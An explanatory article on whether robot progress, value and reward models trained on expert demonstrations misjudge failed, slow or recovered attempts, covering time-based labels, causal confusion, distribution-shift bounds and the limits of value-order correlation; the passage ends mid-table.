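# Do value and reward models trained on expert demonstrations generalise to non-expert trajectories?

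## What are learned value, reward and progress models, and why are they trained on expert demonstrations?

A learned evaluator is a neural network that takes a record of an attempt at a task, usually video plus a written instruction, and returns a number for how well the attempt is going. Engineers use these numbers to train robots and other automated agents, to choose their training data, and to monitor them. Researchers call these evaluators reward models, value models or progress models depending on what the number represents, but they use the terms inconsistently. Most of the evidence on how well such models work comes from robot manipulation (arms and grippers handling objects) and dates from 2025 and 2026, though researchers also apply the same methods to agents that operate computer interfaces.

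### Policies, rewards and values

An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that maps the current observation and the instruction to an action or a probability distribution over actions. The policy is now usually a large neural network. One attempt at a task produces a trajectory, the sequence of observations $o_1, \dots, o_T$ and sometimes the actions between them. A rollout is a trajectory produced by a trained policy acting on its own. An expert demonstration is a trajectory in which a competent operator completes the task without notable errors, typically by steering the robot with hand controllers.

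A reward is a number $r_t$ assigned to each moment of a trajectory. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) defines a reward model for physical agents as a function from the observations and the instruction to a sequence of rewards $r_1, \dots, r_T$. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to increase its expected total reward.

Value concerns what is still to come. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted reward from that state on:

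$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the subscript $\pi$ means that the policy $\pi$ chooses every action from the current state on. Suppose the only reward is a 1 when a cup lands on a plate, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Under a policy that always puts the cup on the plate in 50 more steps, the current state has a value of $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. Under a policy that permanently loses the cup half the time and otherwise also takes 50 steps, the same state has a value of about 0.30. Progress does not depend on the policy in this way, so a cup halfway to the plate has made the same progress under both policies.

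*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that are all called reward models and sorts them by the question their output answers.

| Family | Question | Example of an output |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or about to fail? | A failure score with an alarm threshold |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | A fraction between 0 and 1 |
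| Relative | Which of two states or attempts is better? | A signed step between −1 and 1 |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it in, how long is left, what return can the policy expect? | Seconds to completion |
| Hybrid | Several of these together | Progress, success and a preference between two attempts |

The term "evaluator" covers all five families. A progress model is an evaluator that outputs the fraction of the task completed so far, and it is the easiest kind to build from demonstrations alone. The distinctions between the families matter when something goes wrong. For example, if a robot drops a cup that it can easily pick up again, progress falls, but the expected return may hardly change.

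### How a demonstration becomes training data

The simplest feedback for a robot is whether it succeeded or failed at the end of the task. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not show whether the current behaviour moves the task forward, changes nothing or undoes earlier work. A beginner policy rarely succeeds at a long task, so it makes many decisions without useful feedback. A score at every frame would help, but somebody has to supply those scores for the training videos, and one minute of video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames.

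The usual answer is to use the clock. Take a video of $T$ frames in which an expert completes the task, and give frame $t$ the label

$$y_t = \frac{t-1}{T-1}$$

so that the first frame gets 0, the last gets 1, and the labels in between rise evenly. Details vary. *ProgRM* (2025), on agents that operate graphical computer interfaces, gives $t/T$ as the naive option before proposing a more elaborate one. *Event2Reward* (2026) counts from the first eligible observation to the moment of completion, drops whatever follows, and calls the result a "numerical proxy for progress".

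This label has an exact link to a value function. If the demonstrator receives a reward of −1 for every frame until the task is done, with no discounting, the return from frame $t$ is $-(T-t)$. Rescaling it so that the first frame scores 0 and the last scores 1 gives $(t-1)/(T-1)$. The time label is therefore the demonstrator's own return, on a scale that differs from video to video. *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) uses nearly this form, with targets that rise from −1 at the start to 0 at completion.

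Next comes the fitting. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, a system for teaching robots new tasks from language, train a network $R$ that takes the video up to frame $t$ and the instruction $z$. They minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, z)^2$$

The left-hand sum trains the network to output each frame's time label. The right-hand sum trains it to output zero on a video of an unrelated task, which stops it from ignoring the instruction. Only the first frame has a position marker, because with a marker on every frame the network could compute the answer from the frame number and ignore the image. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a reward model for many kinds of robot, instead predicts a probability for each of ten bins between 0 and 1. Its score is the average of the bin centres, weighted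 by those probabilities.

In a 101-frame video of an operator picking up a cup and placing it on a plate, frame 51 is labelled (51 − 1)/(101 − 1) = 0.5. In a smooth demonstration, the cup is in the air at that point, roughly midway, so 0.5 is a fair description. In a second video of the same length, the gripper closed on nothing at frame 40 and is still empty at frame 51. In a third, the cup slipped out at frame 45 and is lying on the table at frame 51. Both operators recovered and finished by frame 101, so frame 51 is labelled 0.5 in all three videos because the formula depends only on $t$ and $T$.

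The same state can also get different labels. If one operator grasps the cup at frame 31 of 101 and a slower one grasps it at frame 121 of 201, the same grasp is labelled 0.3 in the first demonstration and 0.6 in the second. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe this problem for T-shirt folding in *SARM*, a progress model for long tasks. Flattening the shirt can take few motions or many, so a fully flattened shirt could be labelled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

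It is hard to measure how far elapsed time departs from true progress in real demonstrations, because nobody has the true progress values. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difference from 150 episodes of a two-armed robot flattening and folding cloth. It replaced each frame's time label with the average label of similar-looking frames from other episodes. The corrected labels correlated at 0.98 with the originals, but on 13.4% of frames corrected progress dropped by more than 0.02 over the next 1.7 seconds or so. In one episode, it dropped when the robot's grasp slipped and the garment wrinkled again. The correlation is high partly because the method only averages labels within 0.3 of the original, and the 13.4% depends on how well the method matches images. Still, elapsed time seems to track progress reasonably well over the whole of a successful episode, but poorly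 within a couple of seconds.

Better labels take more work. Chen and colleagues had annotators mark where each subtask begins and ends. They then gave each subtask its average share of the total time across the dataset, and spaced the labels evenly only within a subtask. If flattening a shirt takes up the first 60% of the time on average, the flattened shirt is labelled 0.6 in every video. For computer tasks, *ProgRM* similarly assigns progress to key steps, and the steps between them keep the label of the last key step.

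### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the model's score serves as the reward when nobody has written one. Zhang and colleagues use ReWiND's score at each step as the reward and add a success bonus, which comes from a human supervisor in their experiments. *TimeRewarder* (2025) instead rewards the change in progress from one observation to the next. Ignoring discounting, each step in the 101-frame cup video would then earn 0.01, and a step that undoes work should earn a negative reward.

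A second use is to select or weight training data. Behaviour cloning, the standard form of imitation learning, trains a policy to copy the actions in a dataset, including the bad ones. Chen and colleagues therefore weight each snippet by how much the progress score rises across it. Snippets with a large rise get full weight, those where the score falls get none, and the rest get partial weight. Their robot folded a flattened T-shirt in 83% of attempts, against 8% with plain behaviour cloning on the same data. Zhao and colleagues rank snippets by the rise in corrected progress and add the words "advantage: positive" to the prompt for the top fifth. They then give the policy the same words at deployment.

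The scores are also used to monitor execution. In *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026), an evaluator sorts each moment of a subtask into one of eleven progress classes, and its output triggers the switch to the next subtask. The top class means "done" and covers, for example, the last ten frames of a 110-frame training segment. If such an evaluator reports "done" too soon, the robot can start the carrying subtask before it has picked up the cup. Other monitors raise an alarm or call for a human operator when progress stalls.

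Liang and colleagues note in their survey that some of these jobs are more demanding than others. An evaluator that picks the best of several finished attempts only has to rank them correctly. A monitor has to detect problems as they happen. Providing reward for a learning policy is the hardest job, because the policy shifts towards whatever scores well, including behaviour whose score is wrong.

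In all of these uses, the evaluator has to score trajectories that no expert produced. A policy often fails while it is learning, and a dataset that needs filtering contains some bad trajectories.

### Why expert data dominates

These models are trained on expert demonstrations partly because expert videos are easy to label. The last frame is assumed to have a progress of 1, and the labels for earlier frames are calculated from their time in the video. Some checking is still needed, because operators sometimes leave the recording running after the task is over. For Robometer, Liang and colleagues inspected ten trajectories from each data source to find where the task really ended. Failed attempts can't be labelled this way. If the robot knocks the cup off the table at frame 60 and waves its arm until frame 101, labelling by time gives the last frame a 1, which is clearly wrong, and no simple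 formula gives the right answer. Someone has to watch the video and decide how far the robot had got at each moment. *Robometer* calls such labels ill-defined as well as costly, since progress in a failed attempt may go up and down.

The other reason is that failure data is scarce. People have built robot datasets mostly for imitation learning, where failures contaminate the data. Tian and colleagues argue that curators filter failures out and that companies with robot fleets rarely release theirs. Collecting failures deliberately can damage the hardware, and it is slow because a robot has to act out each one in real time, whereas a language model can produce thousands of bad answers in parallel. Even teams that have already found the errors tend to drop them. The *SARM* annotators recorded the start and end of every mistake they saw, and the team then excluded those trajectories from training.

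The large public collections of human-operated robot data, such as Open X-Embodiment and DROID, consist mostly of successes. The survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues lists some exceptions. RoboMIND includes about 5,000 real failures with their causes. The Robometer training set, which has more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms, includes failed and suboptimal attempts, although using them requires a different training method.

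*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how little error expert demonstrations can contain. In 1,953 expert episodes of parcel handling, annotators marked 18 stretches of error, totalling 461 frames, against more than 584,000 frames of task execution. In the second task, scanning and storing medicine bottles, a policy acted on its own in 244 of 1,203 episodes while an operator stood by to correct it, and error frames make up about 3% of the total. Expert videos are also used in the usual test of a trained progress model, value-order correlation, which checks whether later frames get higher scores.

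### Four kinds of non-expert trajectory

A non-expert trajectory is any that departs from expert behaviour, and the departures call for different responses from an evaluator. In the cup task they look like this:

- Stopped early. The robot grasps the cup, lifts it, and the attempt ends there. Every frame could have come from a good demonstration. A correct score rises to a partial level and stays at it.
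- Failed after an error. The cup slips and never reaches the plate. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, a benchmark for evaluators, distinguish two versions. In an "error continuation" the robot goes on with the remaining steps without correcting anything, so that the arm may perform a perfectly good placing motion with an empty gripper. In an "ineffective recovery" it tries to correct the error, does not manage it, and then goes on.
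- Recovered after an error. The cup slips, the robot picks it up again and places it on the plate. A correct score dips and then climbs to 1.
- Slow but successful. The robot makes no error but pauses or moves hesitantly. A correct score in any given state matches the expert's score in that state, however much time has gone by.

How far the score should drop when the cup slips is partly a matter of convention. The score can measure the current state of the task, so that the slip cancels the credit for the grasp, or it can add up the actions completed so far, so that the credit stays. In the benchmark that accompanies their survey, Liang and colleagues computed both versions for real robot executions, and the final scores differed in over a third of them. They treat the current state as the correct reference, which is sensible if the score is meant to guide a robot that still has to deliver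 the cup.

Real datasets do not divide neatly into expert and non-expert. Every episode in Wang and colleagues' dataset ends in success, but some contain mistakes, including some recorded by expert operators. So training sets often include slow trajectories and ones that recover from an error, with time labels that keep rising through the pause or error. They mostly exclude trajectories that stop early or fail.

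## Why might a model that fits expert demonstrations misjudge other trajectories?

Expert demonstrations provide an evaluator with labels only for the kinds of observation that appear in them. They contain no label for a gripper carrying nothing or a cup lying on the floor. On those observations, the output depends on which rule the network learned from the successes. Many rules fit the successes equally well, and some of them assign the maximum score to a failed attempt.

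### Three models that fit the same demonstrations

Suppose that a clean 101-frame demonstration of the cup task runs as follows. The gripper reaches the cup at frame 31, carries it to the plate over the next 60 frames, then lets go and withdraws in the last 10. The time labels are 0.3 at the grasp, 0.9 on arrival at the plate and 1 at the end. Here are three candidate models:

- The clock model outputs the share of a normal demonstration's length that has gone by.
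- The arm model outputs how far the arm has travelled along its usual path.
- The cup model outputs a score for the cup's situation. Until the gripper holds the cup, the score depends on the distance between the two. After that it depends on how near the cup is to the plate, and on whether the gripper has let go of it there.

All three output the same number at every frame of a clean demonstration, so they have the same training loss and the same loss on held-out clean demonstrations.

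Now let the gripper close just beside the cup, on nothing, while the policy carries on with the rest of the motion.

| Frame | What happens | Clock model | Arm model | Cup model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | The gripper closes beside the cup | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 61 | The empty gripper is halfway to the plate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 91 | The empty gripper arrives over the plate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 101 | The gripper opens and withdraws | 1 | 1 | 0 |

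The cup model's score is back at 0 by frame 61 because the gripper is again as far from the cup as it was at the start. The clock model and the arm model both produce a false success, meaning they score a failed attempt as complete.

Whether the models agree depends on how the trajectory departs from expert behaviour. If the arm freezes at frame 31 and the camera keeps running, the clock model's output climbs to 1 while the arm model's stays at 0.3. If the recording ends at frame 31, all three models correctly give 0.3. So an evaluator can score one kind of non-expert trajectory correctly even if it relies on the wrong feature, such as elapsed time.

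The clock model is the crudest of the three, and it fits real data poorly because demonstrations vary in length. In a 201-frame demonstration, frame 51 is labelled 0.25, where a plain frame counter would give 0.5. ReWiND also deliberately withholds the frame numbers. But a network that sees the whole video so far may still be able to estimate elapsed time, and even a single image gives some indication of it, because the arm tends to be in a particular place at a particular point in the task. An evaluator that takes this elapsed-time shortcut learns how long successful attempts take, and its score rises with time whatever the robot achieves. *Event2Reward* describes the consequence for an agent that trains on changes in the score. If the score keeps rising while the robot undoes its own work, the agent is rewarded for undoing it. This argument shows only that trained evaluators can take the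 shortcut, so how often they do has to be measured.

Let $D$ be the set of inputs that occur in the demonstrations. The training loss depends on a model $f$ only through its outputs $f(x)$ for $x$ in $D$, so two models that give the same outputs on $D$ have the same loss, however much their outputs differ elsewhere. Collecting more demonstrations enlarges $D$, but only with more successes. The model's outputs outside $D$ depend on the inductive bias of the training, which is the tendency of a given architecture, starting point and procedure to arrive at some functions sooner than others.

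### The same problem in policies and learned rewards

Researchers in imitation learning met this problem well before progress models became common. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a human driver. Its input images include the dashboard, where an indicator light comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule is useless when the network itself drives, because the light only comes on once the car is braking.

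They reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. All the policies had close to zero error on held-out expert data. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had lower held-out error but scored fewer points. They also reprint results from a driving simulator, in which one network received the car's past positions and another did not. The network with the history predicted the expert's actions better, but it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other network, and drove little more than half as far.

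These are policies, whose mistakes change their own later inputs, while a model that only scores videos doesn't affect what it is shown. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied reward models, which are closer to evaluators. They trained the models to predict which of two attempts was better in three simulated tasks, then trained policies on the learned rewards. In one task, a robot brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the training attempts approached from the front, so moving the spoon further back usually brought it nearer the mouth. The reward model learned to use signed distance instead of absolute distance, and gave its highest scores when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

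| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher total. Yet Tien and colleagues had trained the models on attempts of varying quality, made by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy, rather than on expert behaviour alone. Those attempts evidently didn't include the kinds of bad behaviour the model needed to see. However, training a policy on a reward amounts to searching for the reward's errors, so these success rates are weak evidence of how the same models would score an ordinary collection of failures. The models also worked from a short list of measured quantities, such as joint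 angles and distances, and had no video.

Choosing between rules that fit the demonstrations equally well requires information that the demonstrations lack. De Haan and colleagues obtain it by asking the expert about selected situations, or by letting candidate policies act and seeing which do well. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, record where human experts look and train the policy to concentrate on those parts of the image. Tian and colleagues attribute reward models' errors to the same kind of confusion, in which signals that merely accompany success in the training data carry too much weight.

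### What an expert's choices reveal about reward

Theoretical work on inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner infers a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal, reaches a similar conclusion. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much the expert's behaviour can reveal about the reward, assuming unlimited data and a finite set of states. The expert's choices restrict the reward in states the expert visits, but in all other states it is "effectively unconstrained", except that leaving the expert's path must not earn more total reward than staying on it.

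Suppose that no expert ever drops the cup in the cup task. A reward function may assign almost any number to a cup on the floor and still fit the demonstrations, as long as dropping the cup on purpose never becomes a better plan than carrying on to the plate. It may also rank different kinds of failure in any order.

A progress model trained on time labels learns even less about non-expert trajectories than inverse reinforcement learning does. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert avoided the alternatives for a reason, so it can infer something about them. Regression onto the labels $y_t$ makes no such assumption, and its squared error doesn't stop the model from giving a dropped cup a score of 1. ReWiND also trains on videos of unrelated tasks, which constrains its scores somewhat, but not its scores for failed attempts at the right task.

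Skalse and colleagues also explain that the ambiguity does no harm when an agent uses the inferred reward to find the best possible policy in the same environment, because every reward that fits the expert's trajectories leads back to the expert's behaviour. Such an agent doesn't need an accurate score for a dropped cup. But an evaluator usually scores agents that are far from perfect, so it needs accurate scores for states the expert never visited.

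### How large the error can get

Robots easily reach states the expert never visited, and the usual guarantees about learning do not cover this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The guarantees assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, but a policy's actions determine its own next inputs. One mistake can lead to observations unlike any in the demonstrations, where further mistakes are more likely. A policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's states may therefore make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound. Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square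 of $T$.

The trajectories that a value or reward model scores differ from the expert demonstrations it was trained on when the policy makes errors that no demonstration contains. If the policy has a 1% chance of making such an error at each step, about 63% of its 100-step attempts ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) will contain at least one.

How much worse can the scores get? Let $P$ be the distribution of expert trajectories and $Q$ the distribution of the new ones. Let $e(x)$ be the evaluator's error on trajectory $x$, meaning the absolute difference between its score and the true completion level, which lies between 0 and 1. Then

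$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[e] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{P}[e] + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_{A} |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event $A$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The mean error under $Q$ exceeds the mean error under $P$ by the most when $e$ is 1 on everything likelier under $Q$ and 0 elsewhere. The excess is then exactly $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, so the inequality holds.

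With a mean error of 0.02 on expert trajectories and a distance of 0.7, the mean error on the new trajectories is at most 0.72. This is a weak guarantee for a score between 0 and 1, but the actual error could be far below it. Suppose that 70% of the new trajectories show failures that occur in no demonstration and the other 30% are just like the demonstrations, so that the distance is exactly 0.7. The familiar trajectories contribute 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 to the mean error and the failures contribute between 0 and 0.7, so the total is between 0.006 and 0.706. If all the failures are empty grasps like the one above, and the evaluator scores each attempt at its last frame, the error would be near the bottom of this range for a model that behaves like the cup model and near the top for one that behaves like the clock model.

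This simple inequality is related to results in domain adaptation theory, which studies models trained on one distribution and used on another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) was an early contribution. The version for classifiers in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) has an extra term for cases where the correct answer to the same input differs between the two settings. Progress models need a similar term. If the 0.02 is the distance from the time labels, one has to add the average gap between time labels and true completion on the demonstrations before the bound applies to true completion.

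In practice, nobody can compute the bound for robot videos, because it depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* notes that this distance cannot be estimated from finite samples for arbitrary distributions, and *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey, adds that it tends to be very large. For example, if the lab films every rollout under a new lamp, an event such as "the table looks slightly yellow" may have probability 1 in the rollouts and 0 in the demonstrations. The distance is then 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, even if the lamp has no effect on the scores. Any useful guarantee requires an assumption about how the two kinds of trajectory resemble each other, which is the subject of *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010).

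### Three quantities called value

The bound assumes that each state has one correct score. But researchers use "value" for at least three quantities, and these give different scores as soon as something goes wrong.

Suppose the robot carries the cup almost to the plate and drops it. The cup now lies on its side next to the plate, just below the open gripper.

| Quantity | Question | Answer in this state |
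|---|---|---|
| True completion | How much of the task is done now? | 0 |
| Expert time to go | How long would an expert still need? | 25 frames, or 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Expected return | How well will the current policy do from here? | 0.06 |

True completion is 0 if it counts the subgoals that currently hold, because the robot is not holding the cup and the cup is not on the plate. An expert would need 25 more steps to pick up the cup and set it down. A full demonstration takes 100 steps, so progress measured by the expert's time to go is 1 − 25/100 = 0.75. The current policy has never trained on a cup lying on its side, so suppose it recovers one time in ten, after 50 steps. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount factor of 0.99, its expected return is 0.1 × 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.06. If further training raises the recovery rate to nine in ten, the expected return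 rises to 0.54, but the other two values do not change.

In a clean demonstration, all three rise together from start to finish. The time label fits any of them, so the training data do not determine which one a network has learned. An evaluator that gives 0.75 to the dropped cup is right about how an expert would do from there, but badly wrong about the policy. Which error matters depends on how the evaluator is used. A monitor that decides whether to call a human operator needs the policy's expected return, because a robot that will probably fail needs help even if an expert could easily finish the task. Someone who wants to know how much of the task an attempt accomplished needs true completion.

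*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) combines three meanings of value in a single method. It defines a value function for a particular policy, describes the value as closeness to completion, and converts it into a number of steps. A state $k$ steps before success has the value $1 - 2\gamma^k$, which falls to −1 when the task is done. When a bowl slips out of the gripper in one episode, the value rises away from −1, then falls again once the robot has picked the bowl up.

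They also describe a problem with expected return that does not arise with expert data. Real robot trials end after a fixed time, and an attempt that needed ten more seconds looks the same in the records as one that would never have succeeded. Counting both as failures makes the policy look worse than it is. To correct for this, they look for states in the unfinished attempts that resemble states from successful ones, and assign them the values of those successful states. So even people who have rollouts must make assumptions to label them.

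### The case for expecting generalisation

None of this shows that evaluators do fail on non-expert trajectories, and there are decent reasons to hope for better.

Pretraining can help a model judge non-expert trajectories. Most recent evaluators start from a network already trained on huge collections of images and text. Such a network may well represent whether a hand is holding a cup before it is trained on any robot demonstrations, so it can easily learn a rule that depends on this. *SRPO* (2025) relies on pretrained features even more directly, to score a policy's failed rollouts without any time labels. It passes videos of successful and failed attempts through a world model, a network trained to represent how scenes change. It then groups the successes into clusters and gives a failed attempt a higher reward the closer it is to the centre of a cluster.

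Pretraining makes wrong rules available as well as the right one. The arm is large and always visible, and it moves smoothly towards the goal, while the fingers partly hide the cup during the carry. A network trained only to fit successes may therefore learn to track the arm, which is easier to follow than the cup. SRPO has a similar weakness. A video of an empty gripper making a perfect placing motion could lie very close to the successes, unless the world model's features give substantial weight to the few pixels where the cup should be.

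The other reason is that large datasets are varied and contain many tasks that share subgoals. A grasped cup is the end of "pick up the cup" but the middle of "put the cup on the plate", so its score has to depend on the instruction as well as the picture. Differences in speed make the clock model fit worse. If the plate is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a model that has memorised one path for the arm will also fit badly.

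But varied successes can help a model separate two features only if those features vary independently among the successes. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a well-known case from CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay to the right. Agents trained on it could confuse getting the coin with running to the right, because the two coincided in every training level. In cup demonstrations, "the closed gripper is approaching the plate" and "the cup is approaching the plate" are true at the same moments, whatever the colour of the cup, the position of the plate or the speed of the operator. Demonstrations of other tasks may help a little. If the robot pushes a drawer shut with a closed, empty gripper, the data at least include a useful movement made with an empty gripper. It is unclear whether a network would apply that to a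 missed grasp in the cup task.

Some experiments suggest that these models can generalise to non-expert trajectories. In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a progress model on videos of people working in kitchens, using frame positions as labels. Without further training on the robot's own tasks, the model produced scores that helped a real robot learn from a dataset in which half of the demonstrations were unsuccessful, so the scores must have carried some information about failures. When the same group trained agents by trial and error in simulation, they kept retraining the model to lower its scores on the agents' rollouts, because they argue that a reward trained only on expert trajectories does not reflect a beginner's actual progress. This retraining helped considerably in opening a door and in hammering. The version without it still beat every competing method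 at opening a drawer and at reaching. In the reaching task, the retraining may even have done harm by penalising an agent that had already become good.

In *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026), simulated agents trained on a time-based progress reward succeeded in 60.8% of attempts under familiar conditions, compared with 54.0% for agents that received only a sparse reward. Under unfamiliar conditions, the figures were 31.1% and 27.1%. Agents trained with a more refined progress estimator reached 67.4% under familiar conditions and 35.3% under unfamiliar ones. Time labels therefore appear to help a learning agent more than they harm it, although the 60.8% to 54.0% gap is not much larger than the reported uncertainty. The training data also contained deliberate perturbations that imitated operators' mistakes, so the model trained on more than clean successes.

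*Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose reward model to decide when a robot should ask a person for help, and reports that it can detect failures effectively from drops and plateaus in the model's score. This result is also encouraging, but some general-purpose reward models, including Robometer, have failures in their training data. Success with such a model is weak evidence of how well a model trained only on expert demonstrations would do.

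A model that fits expert demonstrations should score an attempt about right if the robot does well and then stops, unless the model has learned to treat the passing of time as progress. It should also score slow but successful attempts about right, because they look much like demonstrations. The model will probably do worst on attempts in which the robot loses the object but completes the motion anyway, because most of the video looks like a success.

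## What does a high score on expert test data leave untested?

Researchers usually test a progress model by its value-order correlation (VOC) on videos of successful attempts that were not in its training data. Liu and colleagues compared their RoboValue benchmark with 23 earlier evaluations, 16 of which used VOC. A progress model can do very well on VOC and still give high scores to failed attempts.

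### How value-order correlation works

*Vision Language Models Are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna et al., 2025) introduced VOC to test one evaluator on more than 300 robot tasks, because training a policy on the scores for every task would have been impractical. Earlier researchers had mostly checked by eye whether the score rose smoothly in a few chosen videos, and VOC quantifies that check.

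Take $n$ frames from a successful video, rank them by score, rank them by time, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If no two scores are equal, this is

$$\mathrm{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between frame $i$'s two ranks. VOC is 1 if the scores always rise, −1 if they always fall, and near 0 if they have nothing to do with time. For example, suppose five frames get the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The second and third frames are in the wrong order, so the squared differences add up to 2 and VOC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

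The size of the scores does not affect VOC. A model that gives the five frames 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 has a VOC of 1, even though it scores a finished task at 5%. VOC is therefore useful for comparing evaluators that use different scales, but it cannot measure calibration.

VOC also uses time as a stand-in for progress. If an operator drops the cup, picks it up again and finishes the task, a correct evaluator's score falls at the drop, so its VOC on that video is below 1. The clock model, which outputs only elapsed time, gets 1 on every successful video, so it scores higher than the correct evaluator on videos like this one.

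Ma and colleagues intended VOC for expert videos, and they note that a good evaluator should have a low VOC on poor ones. They also use it to grade datasets. With their own evaluator, VOC averaged 0.74 on RT-1, which human operators recorded, and −0.85 on RoboNet, which robots collected by themselves. It averaged −0.01 on DROID, where many of the low-scoring videos they inspected had poor camera angles or hidden objects. A low VOC can therefore come from a bad evaluator, a bad attempt or a badly placed camera.

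### Scores that rise because the frames are in order

Ma and colleagues built an evaluator called Generative Value Learning (GVL). It uses a general-purpose vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with no training on robot tasks. The model receives the instruction and the frames of a whole video, and returns a completion percentage for each frame.

When the frames were in chronological order, the model tended to return steadily rising percentages whatever the video showed. Ma and colleagues suggest this happens because vision-language models learn from ordered video, so the order itself becomes a cue. They therefore shuffle every frame except the first, which stays in place because many robot videos look plausible in both directions and the model needs a fixed starting point.

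They tested both versions on failures as well as successes. In six simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, they ran a policy that succeeded about half the time, for 1,000 episodes per task. The distributions of VOC for successes and failures were much the same when the frames were in order, but clearly different when the frames were shuffled. When they counted every attempt with a VOC above 0.5 as a success, the shuffled version classified 71% of attempts correctly, or 75% if the model also received one example video.

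So leaving the frames in order inflated VOC but made the scores nearly useless for telling successes from failures. Someone choosing between the two versions by VOC on expert videos could easily have picked the worse one.

Shuffling requires the finished video, so the evaluator cannot monitor a robot during an attempt. Shuffling also removes only one misleading cue. In the cup task, the arm model scores a frame by the arm's position, so it would put the shuffled frames of a failed attempt with an empty gripper in perfect order.

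*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model the video frames in order up to a certain moment, with a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task. Instead of asking for a number, it uses the log probability that the model assigns to the answer "True" as the score. This also needs no reward training. On 497 successful episodes of real robots, the version built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had a VOC of 0.94, compared with 0.86 for Robometer and 0.32 for GVL with the same underlying model.

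Chen and colleagues warn that VOC measures only temporal ordering. An evaluator could ignore the instruction and still do well, so they also paired videos with the wrong instructions and found that TOPReward's scores do depend on the instruction. They also report the average error against completion labels, but they calculate it from progress curves made by rescaling TOPReward's scores within each episode so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This hides whether the original scores were too high or too low overall, and it would be particularly misleading on a failed attempt because the highest score would still become 1.

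### Playing the video backwards

Cycle-VOC is a test for evaluators that rely on elapsed time. Liu and colleagues play a successful video forwards and then backwards as one continuous sequence. During the second half the robot appears to undo its work, so a correct score should fall. Cycle-VOC is the average of two correlations:

$$\text{Cycle-VOC} = \frac{\rho_{\text{forward}} + \rho_{\text{backward}}}{2}$$

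Here $\rho_{\text{forward}}$ is the rank correlation between the scores and rising progress in the first half, and $\rho_{\text{backward}}$ is the rank correlation between the scores and falling progress in the second half. If the scores are constant in a half, its correlation counts as 0.

The clock model's output keeps rising when the video plays forwards and then backwards. It therefore scores +1 on the first half and −1 on the second, for a Cycle-VOC of 0. An evaluator whose output rises to a peak and then stays there scores +1 on the first half and 0 on the second, for a Cycle-VOC of 0.5.

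Here is how the three models from the cup task would do. The last column is for the attempt in which the gripper misses the cup.

| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Final score for a success | Final score for the empty-gripper failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
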